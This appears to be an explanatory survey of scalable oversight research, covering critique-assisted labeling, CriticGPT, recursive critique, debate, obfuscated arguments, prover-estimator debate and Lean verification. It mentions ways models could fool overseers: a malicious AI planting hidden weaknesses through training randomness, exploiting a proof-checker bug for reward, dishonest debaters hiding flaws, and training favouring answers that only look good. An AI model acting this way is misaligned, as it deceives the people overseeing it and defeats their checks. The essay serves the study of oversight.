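Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether models judge answers poorly in the same cases where they fail to improve them. They had a model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult requests. In one example, the model removed the condition from a command to delete inactive users from a database, so the command would have deleted every user. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers, once with feedback about the error and once without.

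The researchers selected cases in which Qwen3-8B had fixed the error only with feedback, which gave them one good and one bad revision of the same answer. Gemini 3 Flash then judged which revision was better. It preferred the good one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix.

The drop doesn't prove that the model had a particular blind spot, because a harder error would make both revising and judging more difficult. The score of 72.2% also shows that Gemini 3 Flash could often recognize a correction that it had failed to make. Self-critique depends on this kind of advantage, but the advantage was smallest where the model most needed outside help.

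Using a stronger judge did not solve the problem. In cases where Gemini 3 Flash had needed feedback to fix the error, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the good revision only 54.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% on the equivalent cases from Qwen3-8B. This resembles the earlier finding that a fixed verifier misses more of a stronger generator's errors. The two Gemini models may also share blind spots, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

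A critic from another model family can help even if it is weaker overall. Gemini 3 Flash generally got more of the facts right in Davidson and colleagues' tests, but when it and GPT 5.4 gave conflicting answers and one of them was right, it was GPT 5.4 about 15% of the time. Changing the method of checking can also help. Song and colleagues found that scoring methods, such as comparing answers in pairs or rating them one at a time, often differed in which answers they kept, and that combining several methods could improve the results.

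## Whether model-written critiques restore human judgment

A critique helps a labeler only if the labeler can tell whether it is right. In the 2022 study, labelers who read model-written critiques noticed more flaws in summaries, but they still missed more than half of the flaws that other labelers had planted. Critiques also helped programmers in later experiments. However, critiques sometimes describe flaws that don't exist, and people often fail to notice when an AI's judgment is wrong.

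### Why a stated flaw may be easier to judge

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* includes an example of how a critique can save a person work. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its function checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer who had overlooked this could confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir".

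Other critiques are harder to judge. Labelers in the 2022 study agreed no more often about critiques than about answers, although some of their disagreement may have been over which of two valid critiques mattered more. Saunders and colleagues also warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. On some topics, checking a critique may be as hard as checking the answer. For example, a critique of a climate plan may depend on an economic claim, which may depend on predictions about the climate.

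### The 2022 assistance experiment

To test whether critiques help, Saunders and colleagues used three summaries for each question. The best model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a deliberate flaw. Six other labelers, none of whom had seen the passage before, then reviewed the summaries. Two reviewed each summary, one with model-written critiques and one without.

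Assisted labelers saw eight critiques from the best model, minus any duplicates, in order of the model's helpfulness scores, which were also displayed. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. There was no time limit.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
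| Misleading summaries: planted flaws that labelers found | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Misleading summaries: valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Across all three kinds of summary, labelers assisted by model-written critiques gave about 50% more critiques. Most of these came from the model, and labelers edited 15.3% of the ones they adopted. The largest increase was in minor critiques, but labelers also reported more major and critical flaws. They took slightly longer, mainly because they had more critiques to write.

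The 54% can't be compared with the study's scaling results because this experiment used longer passages, of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, which the researchers chose to see a larger effect from assistance. Assisted and unassisted labelers can still be compared fairly, since both reviewed summaries from the same model. With critiques, the share of summaries in which labelers found nothing to criticize fell from 46% to 22%, although the summaries were no worse.

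This drop could mean that labelers missed fewer flaws, or that the critiques persuaded them to object to good summaries. The table shows how either could produce the same result for 1,000 summaries.

| | Labelers miss fewer flaws | Labelers make more false objections |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless summaries | 200 | 400 |
| Flawed summaries | 800 | 600 |
| Flawed summaries that pass without critiques | 260 | 60 |
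| Flawed summaries that pass with critiques | 20 | 60 |
| Flawless summaries wrongly faulted with critiques | 0 | 240 |
| Total uncritiqueable without critiques | 460 | 460 |
| Total uncritiqueable with critiques | 220 | 220 |

The misleading summaries help separate the two explanations because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Each writer described the planted flaw, checked whether labelers had found it, and judged whether the labelers' other critiques were valid. The percentage of planted flaws that labelers found was 18 points higher with assistance than without. Each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

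With assistance, labelers wrote more critiques, but the share that were valid barely changed. Dividing the number of valid critiques per summary by that share gives a total of about 0.85 critiques per summary without assistance and 1.35 with it. Invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, so assistance added roughly two valid critiques for every invalid one.

The critic model in this experiment was trained on critiques by the same group of labelers, so it may mostly have pointed out flaws they could have noticed with more care. The labelers also didn't review summaries from weaker models, so the results don't show whether critiques make up for the flaws labelers miss as the summarizing model improves.

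### Reviewing computer code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, tested critiques on harder work. The researchers trained CriticGPT with RLHF, whereas the 2022 critic had only imitated labelers. CriticGPT reviewed mostly Python code that ChatGPT had written for real requests.

The researchers needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to add subtle ones to programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if reporting it in a code review. For example, one program created a list of separate, empty lists. After the edit, all the entries referred to the same list, so changing one would change them all. Contractors were also supposed to check that a critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

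Contractors then compared critiques of the same program without knowing who had written them, using a description of the known bug. They agreed with one another more often with this description than without it. The researchers point out that people may otherwise struggle to check an obscure claim or to notice what a critique has left out. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse on automated tests, probably because the contractors' ratings were less consistent. So critiques can be hard for people to judge, even when they point to specific problems in short programs.

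Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on naturally occurring errors. On inserted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on a typical program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower performance mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. CriticGPT also had an advantage on inserted bugs because it was trained mostly on such bugs.

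The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the critique identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had rated flawless.

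The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% has no such restriction, so the figures don't show that critiques quadrupled the number of errors people found. If CriticGPT had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, for instance, the confirmed cases would be 6% of the total. The result does show that CriticGPT could direct people to errors in work that had already passed a human check, though reviewers found no serious problem in about three answers for each one where they did.

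CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers, although less often than ChatGPT. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include a real bug, but also an invented one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and favoring longer or shorter ones, but they did not know which balance would be best for training.

Contractors could remove some of the invented bugs. In one experiment they started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. The resulting critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. People therefore contributed mostly by rejecting bad comments, which they did more often than they added new ones. The combined critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, though they still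 contained more invented bugs.

The researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines of a program, which may be hard to describe in a critique. They also did not train a model on ratings from labelers who had used CriticGPT. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but acknowledged that a critic could also introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

### Critiques of critiques

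If judging a critique is easier than finding a flaw, judging a critique of that critique may be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea with 32 people who had bachelor's degrees. This is a different team from the one that tested how RLHF affects human evaluators. The experiment used 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks and worked as follows:

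1. Two people each answered a question and explained their reasoning.
2. A critic compared the two answers and chose an answer to the question. A second critic did the same.
3. Another person read both answers and both critiques, then chose a final answer.

A critique here includes a full answer to the question, unlike in the 2022 study. The table shows how often people chose the right answer at each stage. The last column shows the best result from a vote among people at a lower stage, whose combined effort was about the same as for one critique of critiques.

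| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote with equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and people usually took less time to judge critiques than to judge answers. But people at later stages also had more work to build on. Critiques of critiques gained between 0 and 4 percentage points over the best vote. One question is worth 1.56 points, so even the largest gain is fewer than three questions. The researchers also tried a third level of critique, which beat the best vote by 3.9 points in English reading and 2.6 points in mathematics.

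The results were less consistent when an AI wrote the answers and the earlier critiques. The researchers used two Qwen2.5 models on harder mathematics and English questions, which the models answered better than the participants did. In the table's first column of results, a person working alone answers the question, and in the other columns they judge the model's work.

| Test and model | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
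|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did much better with the models' answers than on their own, and they chose the right answer 1.6 to 7.0 percentage points more often than the models had. Judging critiques instead of answers raised accuracy in three of the four settings, but adding another level of critique lowered it in three of the four. These changes also come from only a few questions each, so the experiment gives little reason to expect more levels to keep making the task easier.

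A model's critiques may repeat its mistakes. In a separate test without people, Qwen2.5-14B judged pairs of answers. When both were wrong, its critique reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time. A person who reads two such critiques may see the same wrong answer defended twice. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### When the AI's judgment is wrong

Average accuracy can hide the harm that bad advice does. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the effects of good and bad advice separately. Raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate, and some had help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, with about 72 raters for each type of help.

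Unassisted raters correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when it was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right and did no worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, at 64.0%.

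A critique usually gives a verdict and a reason, so it is closer to the help that misled people. Labelers in the 2022 experiment also saw a score for each critique, which may have made weak critiques more convincing. A critique that quotes the relevant part of the source might be less likely to mislead, but Jain and colleagues did not test this.

The best type of help also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing everything, including the fact-checker's verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were without help.

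*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar imbalance on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Having people answer smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, avoided this imbalance. But when the model was right, people were 25.1 points less accurate with this method than when they saw the two answers, and so less accurate than with no help.

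Experts can miss an AI's mistakes too. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first rated the videos alone. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and said how much they agreed, and they could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

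The analysis covered 26 planted scores, each seen by all 12 experts, giving 312 judgments. Experts disagreed with the planted score in 44% of them. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores, so they were not rejecting its judgments at random. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. A score that is too harsh is similar to an invented flaw, although only 17 of the planted scores were of this kind. The share of errors that experts caught rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores that were two points off to 55% for those that were four points off.

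Experts seldom adopted the errors they missed. They revised 21% of their 312 ratings after seeing a planted score, and 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, moved toward the planted score and away from the right one. Rating the videos beforehand may have protected them, whereas labelers in the 2022 experiment saw the critiques while still forming their opinions.

The AI judge also caught at least one mistake that none of the experts had noticed. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, and one expert commented that they did not know enough to judge. Experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's real scores. No group rated the videos a second time without AI, so part of the improvement may have come from taking another look. The reference scores also drew on the AI's comments. When the researchers used only the experts'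 original ratings as the reference, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

### Several people reading the same critique

Giving several people the same critique may also make their judgments more alike. In *EduPanel*, agreement between experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores and reasons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The higher agreement is an improvement if the AI helped the experts notice real problems, but agreement would also rise if they all accepted the AI's mistakes.

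*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case in which ratings became more alike. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a detailed critique of a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. Four people who read the critique rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, while the conference's four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The researchers suggest that the shared critique may have drawn the new ratings toward the middle.

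This is very weak evidence because it comes from one paper, one critique and four new raters, and no comparison group rated the paper without the critique. Wang, Spinde and colleagues had chosen the paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, so a new group would probably have disagreed less even without the critique. Only two of the four new raters consulted the paper, and nobody knows what rating it deserved. At most, the case shows that people can give similar ratings after reading the same critique.

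If this effect is real, it could make having several labelers check an answer less useful. Suppose each of three labelers misses a flaw 40% of the time, independently of the others. All three miss it 6.4% of the time. Now suppose they share a critic that identifies the flaw 70% of the time, and they all catch it when it does. The rest of the time, perhaps because the critic can detect the flaw but not describe it, each labeler relies on the critique and misses the flaw 80% of the time, again independently. The miss rate for one labeler falls from 40% to 24%, but the chance that all three miss the flaw rises from 6.4% to about 15%. The 2022 experiment could not detect an increase in shared misses, because only one assisted labeler reviewed each summary.

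## What this implies for overseeing stronger systems

Model-written critiques have helped people judge summaries and short programs, which people can mostly check alone given enough time. Developers would need critiques most for work that people can't check alone. Whether critiques would still help there depends on several assumptions, and the alternatives also have limits.

### Four premises of assisted oversight

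The argument for using models to help people supervise equally capable models has four premises:

1. Unaided labelers miss a growing share of flaws as models improve.
2. A critic as capable as the model that wrote the answer can find most of these flaws.
3. The critic will state the flaws it finds.
4. People can reliably judge a critique once they have read it.

| If this is false | What happens |
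|---|---|
| Labelers miss a growing share of flaws | Critiques may save time, but developers could manage without them |
| The critic can find most flaws | Answers pass because the writer and the critic have the same blind spots, and training favors flaws that neither can find |
| The critic states the flaws it finds | Labelers approve answers that the critic had detected as flawed |
| People can judge critiques | A convincing but invalid critique can lead labelers to reject a good answer, and labelers may dismiss a valid one |

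The last three premises can all be mostly true and still leave many flaws unnoticed. Suppose an unaided labeler misses the flaw in a share m of flawed answers. For those answers, let c be the probability that the critic finds the flaw, s the probability that it states a flaw it has found, and j the probability that the labeler accepts the critique. If critiques never talk a labeler out of a valid objection, the miss rate with assistance is

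m × (1 − c × s × j)

If m is 50% and c, s and j are each 80%, assistance reduces the miss rate to about 24%. If a stronger model raises m to 70% and nothing else changes, the assisted miss rate rises to 34%. Keeping it at 24% would require raising c, s and j to about 87% each.

In a discussion they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues warn that if a model became better at writing good answers than at explaining what is wrong with worse ones, training would favor answers that only look good. They therefore recommend training critics until critique is at least as strong as generation.

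### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues use it to explain why critiques are a natural form of help. They compare a person to a computer limited to polynomial time, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and a model to a computer with no limits. They then ask which problems the person can solve correctly with the model's help, even if the model can't be trusted.

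| What people do | Training method | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the task | Imitation | P |
| Judge answers | RLHF | NP and co-NP |
| Judge critiques of answers | Two-step debate | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Judge critiques of critiques | Three-step debate | Third level |

People can demonstrate only what they can do, so imitation goes no further than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. People who judge answers only have to check a proof that the model has found. A computer can check such a proof in polynomial time for a "yes" answer to a yes-or-no problem in NP, or for a "no" answer to one in co-NP.

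Critiques would help, for example, if a railway wanted to know whether any timetable would avoid stranding passengers, whichever of its 40 trains ran late. A person could not check a proposed timetable against all 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) combinations of late and punctual trains. But a critic can name one combination that strands someone, and the person can check that case. The question has the form "is there an answer such that no critique of it is valid?", which is typical of the second level.

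If the railway can reroute trains after a delay, the writer can answer the critique by naming a new route, and the problem moves to the third level. Each further exchange adds a level. Debates that can run for a polynomial number of steps correspond to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

The analogy also suggests a weakness in having people correct answers directly, since they must supply the improvements themselves. Saunders and colleagues therefore expect this method to become less useful as models grow more powerful.

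Unlike the computer in the analogy, people make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of invalid critiques. A sound answer survives one invalid critique 95% of the time, but it survives 20 independent ones only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A critic trained to win would also look for objections that this judge tends to accept. Adding another level lets a model rebut bad critiques, but the judge can misjudge the rebuttals too.

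Real models also have limited computing power. In the theory, an honest critic always finds the best objection if there is one, but a real critic may correctly classify an answer as wrong and still fail to find the mistake.

### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out the optimists' case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike considers it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is winning a soccer match without playing well themselves, and customers can compare smartphones they could not build. Companies spend much less time assessing employees' work than the employees spend doing it. Leike argues that if these assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would do better than their competitors.

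Leike also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours reviewing it. Yet review committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because committees reject most papers and would often agree by chance. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Committees can also agree on a wrong decision.

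Leike acknowledges that evaluating work is sometimes harder than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature. Shops sell many dietary supplements that don't work, because customers would need a laboratory to test them. Work designed to deceive may be especially hard to evaluate. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

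But Leike's argument doesn't require the principle to hold everywhere. Assisted evaluation only has to work well enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as people intend. Those systems could then help with harder cases. Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, even a human researcher who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked.

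### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that verification is easier in general. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says this is probably the root of a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano. People can delegate work to AI and reject what is bad if they can usually verify solutions easily, but otherwise delegation isn't generally viable.

Wentworth points out that using P and NP to argue that solutions are usually easy to check is partly circular, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, a program that eventually stops is easy to write, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

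Defenders of delegation reply that people don't have to accept whatever work they are given. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high can reject one so close to six inches that checking it takes a precise instrument, and ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program whose behavior is unclear.

Human review works less well if the flaw is hidden, because the work may look clear and still be wrong. Verifying that a program is secure can be harder than writing a secure one, since a reviewer has to consider every weakness an attacker might use. Its defenders answer that a critic can search for the weaknesses, and that a programmer can usually confirm a real one quickly once it is pointed out.

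The disagreement is therefore about whether many flaws would remain hard to confirm even after someone points them out. Skeptics argue that people would rarely notice such flaws, so seeing few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. They also cite jury trials, where a lawyer may point out a real flaw in the other side's case and still fail to convince the jury.

Researchers could test whether flaws are easy to check once explained by looking for ones that still take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. Contests to hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code offer some evidence, since the tricks in at least some entries are easy to recognize once explained. But people wrote those programs, and a more capable model might hide flaws better.

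For someone with all the generator's abilities, checking a yes-or-no answer can't be harder than producing it, because they can solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Labelers who supervise a stronger model can't check its answers this way.

### Debate

When a single critique isn't enough, developers have other options, which leave different things for people to judge.

| Method | What a person judges | What the method requires |
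|---|---|---|
| Debate | One disputed point | A model that can locate the flaw |
| Dividing the work | Each piece, and how the pieces fit together | Pieces that people can judge correctly |
| Formal proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one | A task that someone can state formally |

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides which model is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman says the goal is to rely on an answer only when a person fully understands why it is correct.

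*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model proposes a large change to a program. The opposing model objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first model goes through the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which uses code from a shared library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the change.

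Following one line of argument matters because the whole argument may be too long to read. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a computation can have a short version that an AI could judge, while the version that people could judge is too long for an AI even to write out.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports a serious weakness found in test debates between people, mostly on physics questions. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error without either side knowing where the error is.

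A debater can build an argument for a wrong answer by choosing a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process with further claims. Eventually the argument is likely to include enough false claims to support a false conclusion. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

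Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which, and nobody is known to have done that. Dividing each range into smaller ranges doesn't help.

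A judge who checks only a few steps of a long argument may learn very little. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. If the judge checks 20 random steps and finds no error, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 50.5%. If an unsound argument instead had 100 false steps, the same check would raise the probability to about 89%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people might be able to trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified with such arguments.

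They add that the RSA example would probably not cause trouble in practice, since an honest debater could explain why the test is reliable. Leike makes the same reply, but accepts that a model might sometimes have a reliable intuition it can't support. A critic could then point out the lack of evidence, and people would discard the work. This would protect them from a hidden flaw, but they would also discard correct work. If they had no other method, they would have to do such tasks themselves.

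### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. It works roughly as follows:

1. One model, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into subclaims.
2. Another model, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
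4. The models repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

The prover is rewarded for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the reward is greater for larger errors. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it, so the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the estimate will be about 1 point off. The prover therefore gets little reward from an error it can't locate.

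Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on average, an estimator can compete with a dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power. But the protocol can reject correct arguments if they are too fragile. The researchers call an argument ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim leads to an error probability of at most ρ × ε in the conclusion.

For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies find a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favorable studies would leave an even split. If each has a 25% chance of being overturned, the majority could disappear every time in the worst case, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong every time, so ρ is 100. Many mathematical proofs have this form, while conclusions that rest on a lot of independent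 evidence are more stable.

Another limitation is that the guaranteed reward can be very small. On a scale where the maximum is about 1, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With d = 3, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The latter could be hard to detect amid random variation in training.

The proof also assumes that the estimator can use the prover's abilities and that the final human judgment is correct. It therefore doesn't cover a critic much weaker than the model it opposes, or people who all make the same mistake. The original 2025 version by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

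### Dividing work into checkable steps

People can also judge a large task in pieces. In one OpenAI project, people used summaries of a book's chapters to evaluate a summary of the whole book, which was much easier than reading the book. Beth Barnes described a more ambitious version on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks, and the person then solves a larger problem by giving parts of it to the model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, and the process repeats.

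Suppose a task divides into five parts, each of which divides into five more, and so on for four levels, giving 625 small pieces, one of which contains a flaw. In a debate, the judge looks at only one piece, but the critic has to choose the right branch four times to reach the flaw. A critic that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each level will reach it about 66% of the time, compared with 0.16% for one that guesses at random.

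Checking all 625 pieces doesn't require a critic, so it could expose a flaw that neither debater can locate. But it is a lot of work, and if checkers wrongly object to 1% of sound pieces, they will raise at least one false objection to almost every sound task of this size.

Some flaws also appear only when the pieces come together. The chapter summaries of a detective novel might reasonably leave out a minor detail that later reveals the murderer. Someone who read only those summaries could not tell that the summary of the whole book had missed it.

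Saunders and colleagues cite an argument that developers should reward models for steps people can understand, even when rewarding results works better. Some results take years to appear, so developers would be tempted to reward a convenient substitute. They would also have little idea how a model trained only on results would behave in new situations.

### Formal proof as a substitute for critique

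For some mathematics and software, a program can check every step. A proof assistant accepts a proof written in a formal language only if each step follows from the rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how the proof assistant Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

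According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did. Lean would normally have rejected a step that relied on a wrong sign. However, the withdrawals are only weak evidence that the manuscripts with code were more reliable, because all three resulted from one error. An error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without code.

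With Lean, people don't need to check the steps of a proof at all, whereas a critic only helps them find errors. A proof can therefore be trustworthy even if it is thousands of lines long and unreadable. People mainly have to judge what the proof establishes.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof assistant can't guarantee that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended, as *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* emphasizes. The statement might omit part of the theorem, add an assumption that makes it easier to prove, or cover only some cases.

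*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality that an AI coding tool had translated into Lean. The original contained n^(3/2), but Lean evaluated 3/2 as whole-number division, which rounds down to 1, so the formal version contained n instead. For n = 100, the intended value is 1,000 and the formal one is 100. AlphaProof, an AI system that writes formal proofs, quickly proved the wrong inequality. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, attributed the mistake to probably not having reviewed the translation carefully enough. An expert can therefore miss a flaw in a single formal statement, much as a labeler can miss one in a summary.

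Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) translated 430 graduate-level algebra problems into Lean. They could largely automate the translation, but found that checking whether the formal and informal versions matched was the subtlest part of the work.

OpenAI's release has a related problem. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that had any did not state the manuscript's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One manuscript addresses Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript. A reader who assumed from the attached code that Lean had checked the main result would be wrong about 13% of the time.

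In December 2026 OpenAI posted six manuscripts claiming that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A public build report lists the proof of one counterexample as accepted by Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). OpenAI also claims in the manuscripts that infinitely many such spaces exist, which the theorem in that report does not establish.

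People also have to trust the checker and how the model used it. Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness (its ability to reject invalid proofs), and a model might exploit such a bug to earn a reward. The Xena post recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code, but by mid-November nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes AI for formal proofs but warns against formalizing everything as fast as possible, because doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

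Formal proof also can't replace critique when nobody can state the goal precisely. A programmer can state formally that a program must sort a list, but not that a summary should include what matters to its reader. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes verification as an important part of AI safety, but expresses doubt that explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

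### What researchers at AI companies said in 2026

Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what models produced. They relied on this to create training data, review models' behavior and measure progress. Once people can no longer understand what models are doing on many tasks, Leike expects the work to feel more like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Leike considers this the hard, unsolved part of alignment. The July 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate, written partly by researchers at Google DeepMind, also describes exhaustively inspecting powerful AI systems' computations as impossible.

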